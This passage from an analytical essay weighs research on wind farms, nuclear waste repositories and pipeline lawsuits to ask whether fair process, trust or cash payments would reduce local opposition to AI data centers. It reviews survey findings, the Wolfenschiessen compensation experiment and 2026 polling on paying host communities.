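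Local officials were also at a disadvantage. Neither area had hosted a wind farm before, and officials in both told Elmallah and Rand that their main source of information was the developer, with whom they were negotiating over roads and community benefits. Effingham County's commissioners were in a similar position when OpenAI paid for their visit to its Texas site.

This is good evidence that early private deals exclude people, but it doesn't show that exclusion made them oppose the wind farms. Elmallah and Rand did not set out to measure that, and both projects went ahead. Much of the discontent they found had other sources. Of 27 long comments from neighbors, almost half were mainly about construction, operation or what would happen to the turbines once they were retired. One farming family complained of compacted soil. An earlier meeting would have helped with that only if it had changed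 how the developer built.

### Fairness judged in hindsight

On average, the turbines near respondents in the national survey had started operating in 2010, so people were recalling a planning process that had ended at least six years earlier, and they had lived with the turbines since. Someone who can't sleep because of a turbine may look back on the hearing as a sham, and someone who likes the turbines may barely remember being left out. Both would strengthen the correlation between perceived fairness and attitude even if the process had changed nobody's mind.

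The noise results suggest that this happens. People who could hear turbines indoors with the windows closed scored 1.13 points lower on attitude than people who couldn't hear them at all. When Hoen and colleagues added perceived fairness to the regression, that difference shrank to 0.69. So people who hear turbines indoors also tend to call the planning unfair, although the noise began only after the planning was over. The noise may have made them judge the planning more harshly in hindsight. Or developers who ignored residents may also have put turbines too close to their homes, in which case the residents are remembering the planning correctly.

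Walker and Baxter's interviews support the same conclusion. People within a single community gave very different accounts of the planning meetings. Some thought the open houses had gone well and the organizers had listened. Others, who generally opposed the project, called them a waste of time. A developer in Ontario said that opponents had shouted at him constantly at one open house and that their minds were made up. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, at least some of them opposed the project before they attended the meeting.

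Firestone and colleagues found 366 residents who had lived nearby before construction but didn't learn of the wind farm until building began or later. Of these, 10% had a negative attitude, compared with 12% of those who had known in advance. Their average attitude was almost the same, and more of them were neutral. If exclusion were a powerful cause of opposition, these residents should have been the most negative, because they had no chance to object before building began.

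The comparison isn't entirely fair to the exclusion theory, because people who don't notice a wind farm until construction probably already cared less about it, as Firestone and colleagues suggest. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that exclusion alone turns large numbers of people against a project. Exclusion may matter mostly to people who find out about a project, want to take part and don't succeed.

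A survey could avoid hindsight by questioning the same people before a project is announced, after the hearings and again once it is running. Neither the US nor the Canadian survey did this. The US researchers asked people what they had thought before construction, but those answers also relied on memory.

The surveys also leave out every wind farm that opponents stopped. The projects with the worst planning may never have been built, in which case the surveys would understate the damage that exclusion does. Or opponents may have stopped well-run projects at treasured sites, which would make process look more important than it is.

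### How much of the association survives

In every study, adjusting for more of people's other opinions and circumstances weakened the link between process and opposition but did not eliminate it.

| Analysis | What the figure measures | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoen and colleagues | Attitude gap between "very fair" and "not at all fair" | 2.27 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Firestone and colleagues | Change in attitude per point of perceived fairness | 0.251 | 0.137 | 55% |
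| Walker and Baxter | Link between approval and being able to affect the outcome | 0.463 | 0.330 | 71% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the teams used different scales and adjustments. Hoen and colleagues added adjustments for general attitudes to wind power and opinions about its effects on property values and the landscape. Firestone and colleagues had already adjusted for general attitudes, and added adjustments for the turbines' appearance and noise. The figure from Walker and Baxter is probably too high, because their measure of approval combined support for the project with approval of "the way" it was planned, so views of the process were part of both variables being compared.

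The last column does not show how much of the link is causal. If a resident disliked wind power from the start, and therefore disliked both the hearing and the turbines, adjusting for general attitudes correctly removes that false link. But if a developer's dishonesty made a resident so angry that he came to find the turbines ugly, adjusting for appearance removes part of the real effect of the process. No adjustment for other opinions can remove the effect of hindsight, because people gave all their answers at the same time.

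Experiments avoid these problems, and Hoen and colleagues also call for experiments on fairness. In the Swedish experiments, procedure affected acceptance much less than outcome did. Those experiments were about other subjects, so they can't show how large the effect is for wind farms, but they make it more likely that much of the link between fairness and attitude comes from people judging the process by its result. Exclusion probably turns some people against wind farms, but far fewer than the raw correlation suggests.

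### What kind of participation seems to matter

Having a say did not, by itself, make much difference to people's attitudes in either survey. Firestone and colleagues first estimated how four features of the process related to perceived fairness, and then how fairness and the same four features related to attitude. As in the Swedish experiments, each feature's total is the sum of its indirect link to attitude, through perceived fairness, and its direct link. For developer openness, one step up a five-step agreement scale was associated with an attitude score 0.361 points higher, with 0.240 through fairness (0.955 times 0.251) and 0.121 directly. Going from "disagree" to "agree" is two steps, or 0.72 points on the five-point attitude scale.

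| Going from "disagree" to "agree" that | Through perceived fairness | Directly | Total change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer was open and transparent | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| The community could influence the outcome | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| I had a say | 0.10 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.16 |
| The community had a say | 0.10 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.10 |

These totals would be effects only if every link in the chain were causal, and they are probably too large for the reasons above. Their order is more informative than their size. Openness ranks first by a wide margin, but it is a vague judgment of character that people may base on whether they like the result. Whether the community got any turbines moved is a more factual question.

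Walker and Baxter found a similar pattern in Canada. They measured four aspects of process: information, opportunities to take part, the developer's conduct and the ability to affect the outcome. Only the last still predicted approval after all the adjustments. The two surveys' findings on openness therefore differ, but in both, influence mattered more than a chance to speak.

Influence is also the least purely procedural of these features. Firestone and colleagues gave the number and location of turbines as examples of what a community might influence. A resident who gets a turbine moved gets both a fairer process and a quieter house. In Nova Scotia, a couple worried that their clothesline was too close to the construction, so the workers put up a sturdier pole and asked where they wanted it. The workers were considerate, but the couple also got a better clothesline. Surveys can't show whether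 residents would value influence as much if it didn't change the result.

There is less evidence on timing. Early involvement gives people more chance to change a plan, since a developer can easily move a turbine before signing the leases but hardly at all afterward. But none of these studies compared opposition at similar wind farms that had consulted early and late. Local ownership is also unproven as a remedy. In Walker and Baxter's final regression, the share of a project owned by the community made no significant difference to approval.

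### How a data center differs from a wind farm

Wind developers usually start with a public that likes wind power. General attitudes to wind power were among the better predictors of how people felt about their local wind farm, and 96% of those who liked the look of the turbines saw them as a symbol of progress toward clean energy. Pew's survey suggests that data centers don't start with comparable goodwill, so their developers may have fewer potential supporters to keep through a fair process or lose through an unfair one.

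But secrecy could matter more for data centers than for wind farms. A wind developer needs leases from many landowners, which makes its plans hard to keep secret, whereas a data center developer can buy one large site through a shell company and ask officials to sign NDAs. Anyone can also visit a wind farm to see and hear the turbines. A resident can't see how much water a data center will draw or how it will affect power bills, and depends on figures that the company or the county may be withholding. If people use fairness as a substitute for facts they can't check, they have more reason to do so with data centers.

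Residents also have different ways to influence a wind farm and a data center. They can ask a wind developer to drop three turbines out of 40. A data center is usually a few very large buildings on one site, so a community that wants to change the plan has to bargain over water limits, generator noise, buffers and who pays for the grid. Those terms can matter as much to neighbors as the position of a turbine, but many of them are in the contracts that officials negotiate under NDAs. Power bills are even harder to settle locally, because a new data center can affect customers across a utility's whole territory, and most of them can't vote in the county that approves it.

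## Nuclear waste: perceived risk, trust and payment

Neighbors of a nuclear waste repository depend on other people's figures even more than neighbors of a data center do. A repository is a network of deep underground tunnels that must isolate the most dangerous waste for many thousands of years, so nobody alive today will find out whether the safety calculations were right. The comparison is limited because a data center holds nothing as dangerous as spent nuclear fuel, though Gallup found more Americans opposed to a local data center than to a local nuclear power plant. Nuclear waste is still a useful case because governments have both imposed sites and asked communities to volunteer, and because researchers have tested how neighbors respond to offers of money.

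### Imposed and voluntary sites

In 1982 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several sites for a nuclear waste repository before choosing one. In December 1987 Congress dropped the comparison and ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, in a law Nevadans call the "Screw Nevada bill." The state had the right to object, but Congress could overrule the objection and did so in 2002. The department applied for a construction license in 2008. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and the repository has never opened.

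Finland gave its municipalities a veto the same year that Congress singled out Nevada. Posiva, the nuclear utilities' waste company, studied four sites in detail, and Eurajoki, on the west coast, accepted the repository in 2000.

Sweden's waste company, SKB, first looked for willing hosts in the north. Storuman voted 71% against further study in 1995, Malå voted 54% against in 1997, and SKB left both. It then concentrated on municipalities that had nuclear facilities or were near them. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station.

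Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to volunteer as hosts in 2010, and 22 came forward. By 2024 two areas of Ontario remained. South Bruce voted 51.2% in favor of hosting, but the organization chose the other area, near Ignace. Ignace's council and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to continue, although the Nation described its vote as consent to further study, not approval of the project.

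| Site | Could local people refuse? | Main votes | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, United States | Nevada could object, but Congress could overrule it | House 306–117 and Senate 60–39 to overrule Nevada, 2002 | No license to build |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Yes | Council 20–7 in favor, 2000; parliament 159–3 in favor, 2001 | Repository built |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Yes, with a narrow exception for the national interest | Council 38–7 in favor, 2020 | Under construction since January 2025 |
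| Near Ignace, Canada | Yes, under the waste organization's own policy | Town council and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation in favor, 2024 | Site chosen, federal approval still needed |

Consent is only one of the differences between these cases. Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived with reactors for decades, and many residents worked in the industry or knew someone who did. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, but Yucca Mountain is next to the test site where the federal government began exploding nuclear weapons in 1951. Yucca Mountain was also supposed to take up to 70,000 metric tons of waste from across the country, while Finland's repository is for about 6,500 tons from Finnish reactors. Harry Reid, one of Nevada's senators, led the Senate majority from 2007 to 2015 and used the position to block the project. Nye County, which contains the site, has been much more supportive of the project than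 the state has.

Asking for volunteers also works partly by finding people who were never strongly opposed. SKB went elsewhere after Storuman and Malå, without changing minds there. A data center developer who let communities refuse would probably meet less opposition too, and everyone might be better off. But this wouldn't show that a fairer process could win over the opponents in Botetourt.

Some searches for a volunteer host have failed. The 1987 law that picked Yucca Mountain also created a federal negotiator to look for a willing host, but the office closed in 1995 without finding one. In northwest England, two borough councils voted in 2013 to continue a search for a site, but Cumbria County Council stopped it. A veto is also not always necessary for a site to open. New Mexico had no veto over the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which has accepted waste from the nuclear weapons program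 since 1999, but leaders in nearby Carlsbad, a potash-mining town, wanted the jobs.

### Whether people care more about danger or fairness

Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Nevada residents by telephone for *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990). How people would vote on Yucca Mountain depended mainly on how serious they thought the risks were, including risks to future generations, and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site. The researchers also described tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for 20 years, but larger rebates made little difference.

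In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (1991), Paul Slovic, James Flynn and Mark Layman investigated the sources of this fear using surveys in which 3,334 people gave their first thoughts on hearing the words "underground nuclear waste repository." More than half of the roughly 10,000 answers were negative ideas such as danger, death and pollution, and hardly any were positive. Slovic and his colleagues traced the fear to nuclear weapons and accidents, and the distrust partly to the Department of Energy's record of contamination at its weapons plants. Much of that history had nothing to do with how Congress chose Nevada. A fairer way of choosing the site might have avoided some of the resentment, but people would still have known about the weapons plants.

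In Sweden, Lennart Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg directly compared fairness and perceived risk as explanations in *Fairness, Risk and Risk Tolerance in the Siting of a Nuclear Waste Repository* (2001), and gave fairness a smaller role. Sjöberg's *Attitudes and Risk Perceptions of Stakeholders in a Nuclear Waste Siting Issue* (2003) reports a mail survey of four communities that were debating a repository, with 2,548 respondents and a response rate of 43.9%. *Local Acceptance of a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository* (2004), also on four municipalities, links people's views on siting to their attitude to nuclear power, the kind of risk they perceived, and trust.

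Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues (2012), in *The Process Matters*, came to a more favorable conclusion about fairness. They asked people to rank 11 descriptions of how Switzerland might choose a repository site. Each description combined a process, a rule for picking the region and a national outcome. The unfair process lacked binding rules, gave out information selectively and limited participation to panel discussions. The fair one had clear rules, open information, active participation and a fund for independent experts, which would satisfy several of Leventhal's criteria. The outcome was whether the country would build a repository and whether it would build new reactors. The researchers used the rankings to calculate how much weight people gave to each part.

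| Participants | Outcome | Process | How the region is picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 people from universities, mostly students | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| 56 people from outside universities | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| 83 trainee teachers | 28% | 45% | 27% |

Outcome carried the most weight in the first two groups, but process carried the most in the third, the trainee teachers, most likely because the design changed. For the trainee teachers, the researchers removed renewable energy and electricity imports from the outcome and split what was left into two yes-or-no features. Krütli and colleagues acknowledge that features with two options tend to get less weight than features with three, regardless of what people think of them.

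The percentages for the second group may also understate the importance of process. On a scale where the average description scored 5, the best outcome with an unfair process scored only slightly higher (4.94) than the worst outcome with a fair process (4.75), both with the fairest rule for picking the region. The percentages are probably averages of each person's own weights. If so, someone who wants new reactors and someone who opposes them both add to the weight on outcome, even though their preferences cancel out in the average score.

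These results are more compatible with the Nevada and Swedish surveys than they seem. Kunreuther and Sjöberg asked about a repository that might come to people's own area. The Swiss participants ranked national scenarios in which all the candidate regions offered similar safety, so perceived danger could hardly outweigh fairness in their rankings. "Positive" meant that Switzerland would build a repository somewhere, not that the participant would live beside it. The Swiss studies are good evidence that people prefer a fair process when other things are equal, but they provide little evidence that a fair process would lead people to accept something frightening. In later slides on this research, Krütli (2015) calls a fair procedure a prerequisite for acceptance but no guarantee of it. The slides also rank clear rules, transparency and meaningful information above voice and decision power.

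### How a bad process raises perceived risk

A bad process can make people more afraid, as secrecy did for McCallister in Texas, which complicates any comparison that treats fairness and risk as separate. Few residents can check a calculation of how groundwater will move through rock over 10,000 years, so they judge the people who made it on their record of answering questions, admitting mistakes and keeping promises.

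Secrecy is evidence of harm if harmful projects are kept secret more often than harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident thinks 10 in every 100 data centers would damage local wells, and that officials hide the water figures for 8 of those 10 and for 36 of the 90 harmless ones. Of the 44 secret projects, 8 are harmful, so learning that a project's figures are secret should raise the resident's estimate from 10% to 18%. Learning that they are public should lower it to under 4%, since only 2 of the 56 open projects are harmful. But if developers hid the figures for every project, secrecy would carry no information, and the estimate should stay at 10%. Developers who say that NDAs are routine are in effect arguing that secrecy carries no information. This would be a good argument if residents knew how common NDAs were and believed that harmless projects used them as often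 as harmful ones.

Trust is also easier to lose than to gain. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only good news with a strong effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have the legal power to shut it down. If residents near a data center think the same way, an independent body that could order cuts in water use might reassure them more than an open house would. The nuclear plant's board would also protect residents, so its effect on trust isn't purely procedural.

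Sjöberg argued in *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001) that researchers have exaggerated the importance of trust, which explains only a small part of the differences in how much risk people perceive. People can believe that an expert is honest and competent and still think that nobody knows enough about the distant future. That objection is stronger for nuclear waste than for data centers, because a data center's monthly water use can be metered, although metering can't show what state the aquifer will be in 30 years from now.

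People's attitudes to a technology can also shape their trust in its regulators. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined British attitudes to genetically modified food in *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005) and concluded that trust in the regulators was more a consequence of people's general view of the technology than its cause. Similarly, someone may distrust a county's water study because they already dislike AI. A correlation between distrust and perceived risk therefore can't show how much harm a bad process has done.

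### When an offer of money halved acceptance

Offering people money can increase their opposition to a facility, although it should reduce it if they object mainly because the facility will leave them worse off. The best-known evidence comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village in the canton of Nidwalden that was a candidate site for a repository for low- and medium-level waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents in 1993 and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997).

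Interviewers first asked people whether they would accept the repository in their community, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would compensate every resident of the host community. The offer was $2,175, $4,565 or $6,525 per person per year, depending on the group. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, and the amount made no difference. The interviewers then raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for everyone who had refused, and one person changed their mind. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

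Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is that payment displaced civic duty. The waste has to go somewhere, so people may accept it as their share of a national burden and may value doing so. Suppose a resident sees the repository as a $10,000 loss but values doing her duty at $12,000, so she accepts it. If a $5,000 offer makes accepting feel like a sale, she no longer feels she is doing her duty, the $5,000 doesn't cover her loss, and she refuses. Economists call this crowding out. In this simple form, though, an $11,000 payment should change her mind. The Swiss offers came to tens of thousands of dollars a year for a family of four, and raising them changed almost nobody's mind.

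Another possibility is that people read a large payment as a sign of danger. Only about 6% of the Swiss respondents said they saw a connection between the money and the risk, but people don't always notice their own inferences. *Informative inducement* found in experiments that people had a strong tendency to assume research studies were riskier when they paid more, even though research guidelines usually forbid paying participants extra for risk.

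Of the people who refused, 83% explained that they could not be bribed. This objection is partly procedural, because a bribe is an improper way to get someone's agreement. It differs slightly from civic duty, since someone who felt no duty to take the waste could also object to being bribed.

There are good reasons to doubt that real payments would halve support. The offers were hypothetical, and the interviewers put both questions to the same people. Someone who has just agreed to the repository for the country's sake may take the second question, which offers payment, as a test of character. The interviewers could have avoided this by asking half the sample only about the repository with payment.

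### How Wolfenschiessen voted

The village later voted to accept a real offer. Under a 1994 agreement, Wolfenschiessen would receive 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for 40 years, and the canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same amount, according to Année politique suisse's *Autorisation d'un dépôt pour déchets faiblement et moyennement radioactifs*. The village had about 2,100 residents, so its payment would have been roughly 1,700 francs per person per year. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% voted in favor of hosting the company that would build the repository, and 70% in favor of the necessary zoning change.

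So a majority accepted the repository with payment, a year after only a quarter of survey respondents had said they would. Differences between the offers may explain the change. The money would now go to the municipality rather than to individuals, as part of a negotiated contract that residents voted on as a whole. A payment for the village's roads and taxes may not feel like a personal bribe. Residents had also had another year to think about the project, and the voters were not the same group as the survey respondents.

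The canton had the final say on the mining concession, and voted 52.5% against it in June 1995. The free electricity it would have received was worth only about 100 francs a year for each of its roughly 35,000 people. The company then proposed only a test tunnel, which people expected to have a better chance. In 2002, 57.5% of the canton's voters rejected that too, while the village, which stood to gain financially, again voted in favor, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The villagers lived closest to the site and had the most to fear. Payment could explain their support, as could familiarity with the project.

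Switzerland then changed its nuclear law so that cantons could no longer veto a repository. In a later cantonal vote that had no power to block the project, nearly 80% opposed a repository at Wellenberg, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*. People may have been angry about losing the veto, and also about being asked a third time. Krütli suggests that an unfair process "might have a 'long memory'." The national search has nevertheless gone ahead without a cantonal veto. In 2022 the waste organization chose a site near the German border, after more than a decade of extensive local participation.

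### Cash offers to data center neighbors

President Trump proposed in a social media post on October 21, 2026 that companies wanting popular data centers pay a "dividend" to the host community, to individuals in it, or to both. He wrote that financial deals had already made very unpopular data centers very popular, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities to make data centres* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) notes that he named no such deal and gave no amount, funding method or timetable. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, had promoted the idea earlier, using Alaska's annual payments to residents from oil revenue as its model.

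Researchers have used two surveys to estimate how much money it would take to win local support. In June 2026, the University of Virginia asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center to imagine that a tech company and their local government were negotiating a one-time tax rebate for all residents, and asked how large it would have to be for them to say they supported the data center. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county, which has 24,000 people, would cost $240 million, only about 1% of the announced cost of OpenAI's data center in Effingham County.

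In October, Heatmap Pro asked 2,500 registered voters whether they would accept a one-time cash payment in exchange for a data center near them. A majority said no amount would be enough. Heatmap reports that among those who would take the money, the median amount was around $10,000. The average was $146,000 because a number of people entered the maximum of $999,999.

The two $10,000 figures measure different things. The university doesn't explain whether the Virginia median includes people who refused any sum. If it does, about half of non-supporters would change their minds for $10,000 or less, which would bring total support to roughly 59%. In the Heatmap poll, fewer than half of voters named a price, and only about half of those named $10,000 or less, so fewer than about a quarter of all voters, supporters included, would accept $10,000. If the Virginia median leaves out the refusers,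 the two surveys are closer.

Wording may account for much of the remaining gap:

| | University of Virginia, June | Heatmap Pro, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who named a price | People who opposed a local data center or had no opinion | Registered voters, whatever their view |
| Form of payment | Tax rebate for all residents | Cash payment to the respondent |
| Who arranges it | Company and local government, in negotiation | Not specified |
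| What the person gives in return | Saying that they support it | Having it built near them |
| Refusing any amount | Not part of the question's wording | Explicit option |

The Virginia question had people name a price for their support and gave them no clear way to refuse, while Heatmap's let them reject the idea. A tax rebate also sounds like public policy, while cash in exchange for consent sounds like a deal, and the Swiss experience suggests that people react differently to the two. Some people in Virginia presumably used the amounts they entered to refuse anyway. *Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned notebook that seems to be an early analysis of the Virginia survey, records 141 people who asked for more than $1 billion and one strong opponent who entered minus one dollar. The largest sum was a 1 followed by 308 zeros.

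The timing was also different, because by October the midterm campaign was under way and the president had begun to mention payments in speeches. Shaunna Thomas runs Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with the Democrats, which held focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa in August and September. She told Heatmap that voters heard the proposal as a bribe specifically because it came from Trump. Her group campaigns against the AI industry, so she has reason to emphasize this. Heatmap also takes the Republicans' losses in November as a sign that the dividend failed, but an election about many issues is weak evidence about one proposal without details.

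The sponsors of the two surveys also had different interests. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the Virginia project's overview page, describes public opinion as a "critical resource" that the country needs to win the AI race. A group with this view would naturally ask what public support costs.

Real offers have had a poor reception so far. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, NorthPoint, the developer of an Amazon-linked data center project, proposed paying residents $10,000 each in cash. That was the median price in both surveys, yet residents compared it to a bribe. *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side* (Collins, 2026) also reports this reaction. In De Soto, Kansas, Digital Realty is offering neighbors of its proposed data center a tax credit of $1,000 a year for ten years, which also totals $10,000 but is worth only about $7,700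 today at 5% interest. Reactions there have been mixed. If the milder response is real, the form of the payment may matter more than its value, but two towns and a few press reports can't establish that. The people who complain to reporters may also be a minority of those who would accept the money.

### What a refusal reveals about motive

A person who turns down $10,000 may think it is too little. Someone who expects a data center to take 5% off the value of a $400,000 house would lose $20,000 before counting noise or higher power bills. A better offer would meet that substantive concern. The Virginia results suggest that many non-supporters reason roughly like this, because the median price rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 for those above $150,000. People who refused purely on principle would have no reason to ask for more when they earn more.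 The same pattern means that a developer could buy consent for less in poor communities.

Other refusals have little to do with the amount. A farmer may think no sum can replace an aquifer. An opponent of AI may see the money as payment for helping to build something dangerous. A resident who learned of the project from a leaked email may not believe the company will pay, or may object to a developer buying consent that the county should have sought openly. The farmer and the opponent of AI have substantive concerns, and the resident has a procedural grievance, but all three would tick "no amount." Some people who tick it would be bluffing in the hope of a higher offer.

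People's motives are no clearer when they accept the money. Somebody furious about a secret contract might take $10,000, drop their opposition to the building and still vote against every commissioner who signed the contract. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute thinks Heatmap's question made the idea less appealing by offering a one-time payment, and that people would respond better to dividends "in perpetuity." He may be right, but a better response to larger or longer payments wouldn't show why people had objected.

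Developers would learn more about why people object by varying the kind of compensation they offer than by raising the amount. A developer could promise to replace any well that runs dry, guarantee house prices within two miles, or give the same money to the county's schools. People who refuse cash but accept the well guarantee are probably worried about water. Sweden made its payments look less like buying consent. In 2009 the nuclear industry agreed to invest 1.5 to 2 billion kronor in the two finalist municipalities, with three quarters going to the one that did not get the repository.

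The timing of an offer could also matter. Wolfenschiessen's residents saw the terms before they voted on them, while a payment that arrives after officials have signed a secret deal can look like hush money. If a county offered identical payments before the decision in some districts and after it in others, and residents called only the late offers bribes, they would be objecting to how their consent was sought, not to putting a price on the harm.

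## Pipelines: procedure as a means of stopping a project

Neighbors who can't be persuaded or paid to accept a project can still sue, usually by arguing that officials broke the rules in approving it. Opponents of several North American oil pipelines won in court over hurried consultation or incomplete environmental studies. Many of them were mainly afraid of oil spills, but they argued about procedure because judges could rule on it.

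### What judges will and won't decide

Judges in the United States and Canada generally let elected officials decide whether a project is wise. They check whether officials gave proper notice and did the consultations and studies the law required. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." A federal agency may approve a pipeline even after concluding that it could foul a river, but a court can send the approval back if the agency never studied the river. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about how much to study, so the argument that an agency studied too little is now weaker than it was for the pipeline opponents below.

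A procedural win usually returns the decision to officials without forbidding the project. If the same officials complete the missing step and vote the same way, opponents have only delayed the project. But a delay can be enough to stop it if there is an election, the market changes or a lender grows nervous in the meantime.

### Northern Gateway: quashed and never redone

Northern Gateway was a plan for two 1,178-kilometer pipelines between Alberta and the port of Kitimat in British Columbia, one of which would take oil to tankers. Several First Nations (Indigenous peoples) sued, and OKT Law's *Northern Gateway approval quashed* explains that many were coastal nations worried about tanker traffic. But twenty-six Aboriginal partners, representing about 60% of the Aboriginal communities along the route, supported the project and had a stake in it, according to RAVEN's *Pull Together to Stop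 Enbridge Northern Gateway*.

In December 2013, a review panel recommended approving Northern Gateway, with 209 conditions. The government then had to consult First Nations directly before the cabinet decided, a process described in *Note to Canada on the Northern Gateway Project* (Mascher, 2016). First Nations had 45 days to put their concerns in writing, and officials allowed another 45 days to meet with all the nations. The officials said they could only gather information and had no authority to make decisions. They ignored requests for more time, including some from nations that wanted better studies of how an oil spill would spread. The cabinet approved the project in June 2014.

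In June 2016, two of three judges on the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval of the Northern Gateway pipeline in *Gitxaala Nation v. Canada*. Most of the legal challenges failed, including a majority of those about consultation, according to *The Northern Gateway Project and the Federal Court of Appeal*. The majority found the approval reasonable under ordinary administrative law and dismissed challenges to the panel's environmental report, because only the cabinet could decide whether the report was deficient. But it ruled that the government had failed to discuss the First Nations' concerns properly. Mascher points out that the majority's main examples of this failure were gaps in the research on oil spills.

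The same worry about spills failed as a challenge to the environmental report but succeeded as evidence of poor consultation. A lawyer trying to protect the coast would therefore have argued about consultation, whatever the clients cared about most.

The government could have repeated the direct consultation and approved the pipelines again, but it never tried. The majority thought a new consultation need not take long, though Mascher doubted this because the missing studies would take time. Justin Trudeau had become prime minister in 2015 after promising to oppose the project, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Two “Yeses” and One “No”* quotes him as saying that "the Great Bear Rainforest is no place for a pipeline." In November 2016, the Government of Canada announced that his cabinet had rejected the application because tankers would have to pass through the rainforest's Douglas Channel. This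 was a substantive reason, close to what the coastal nations had feared. The lawsuit helped stop the project because a government that opposed it could refuse an open application instead of having to revoke an approval. Nobody held a better consultation, so it is unknown whether one would have changed anyone's mind.

### Consultation as a right

Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could affect their established or claimed rights. The consultation must be deeper when the claim is stronger or the possible harm is more serious. The duty doesn't give a nation a veto while its claim is unproven. Mascher argues that governments should still seek consent where a nation has a strong claim to own the land, because they may have to cancel a project built without that consent once the nation proves its title.

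A First Nation that sues over consultation is enforcing its own right, which doesn't depend on whether it also wants to stop the pipeline. These lawsuits should therefore not be treated as environmental campaigns in disguise. A nation could consider a pipeline safe and still object that the government approved it without a proper discussion. The distinction between procedure and substance also fits these disputes badly, because a nation with a claim to land has an interest in who decides its use as well as in what happens there.

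### Trans Mountain: quashed, redone and built

Trans Mountain already carried oil from Edmonton to the Vancouver area when its owner proposed a second line beside it. The cabinet approved the expansion the day it rejected Northern Gateway. In August 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal quashed that approval too. The energy regulator had left tanker traffic out of its review, and the government had again consulted First Nations inadequately, according to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Coldwater First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General) 2020 FCA 34*. The government completed its purchase of the pipeline the day after the ruling.

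This time officials did redo the faulty steps. The regulator studied the tankers, and the government held another round of consultation, changed some of the project's conditions and approved it again in June 2019. Several First Nations sued again. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Coldwater First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020) records their argument that the government could not approve the project until it had resolved all their concerns, including oil spills, shipping and the effect on an aquifer. The court unanimously ruled against them. Fasken's *Second Round of Consultation Sufficient for Trans Mountain Pipeline to Proceed* (2020) quotes the court calling the second round "anything but a rubber-stamping exercise." The expanded pipeline opened in May 2024 at a cost of about 34 billion Canadian dollars, five times the 2016 estimate, though the lawsuits were only one cause of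 the overrun.

Commentators disagree about whether the second round of consultation was fair. Torys' *Federal Court of Appeal upholds approval for the Trans Mountain Expansion Project* (2020) emphasizes the two-way dialogue and the amended conditions, but the law firm had worked on the consultation for the government. Indigenous Watchdog published the opposite view, that the judges looked only at whether the cabinet had reasonably assessed its own consultation. The cabinet was also assessing a project that the government now owned.

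The remaining challengers' concerns about water and oil suggest that they had objections besides poor consultation, and that consultation was probably not the main one. But they also said the government had not fixed the consultation. Two other First Nations withdrew before the hearing after signing agreements with the pipeline company. Better consultation may have helped produce those agreements, but the agreements also changed what the nations would get from the project.

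### Dakota Access: faulted while the oil flowed

The Dakota Access pipeline carries oil about 1,170 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It crosses under Lake Oahe, on the Missouri River, half a mile upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe feared that a leak would contaminate its drinking water and harm the fishing and hunting that its treaties protect. It sued the Army Corps of Engineers in July 2016, and thousands of people joined protest camps near the crossing. In December the Army withheld the easement for the pipeline to cross under the lake. The Trump administration granted it two months later, and the pipeline was in service by June 2017.

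That same month, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Corps had not properly studied how a spill would affect the tribe's hunting and fishing. The Corps looked again and reached the same conclusion in 2018. In March 2020 Boasberg ordered it to prepare a full environmental impact statement because it had not answered serious expert criticism, including of the leak detection system. He canceled the easement in July and told the company to empty the pipeline. An appeals court upheld the order for a full study and the cancellation of the easement but let the oil keep flowing. When the Corps published a draft of the study in September 2023, the pipeline had been running for six years.

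The tribe won much of its procedural case but still lives downstream of the pipeline. Its victories might have helped it more before construction, when a judge could have delayed the project without shutting down a working pipeline. Residents who learn of a data center late face a similar problem, since a court may be less willing to stop the project once its computers are installed.

### How often communities organize

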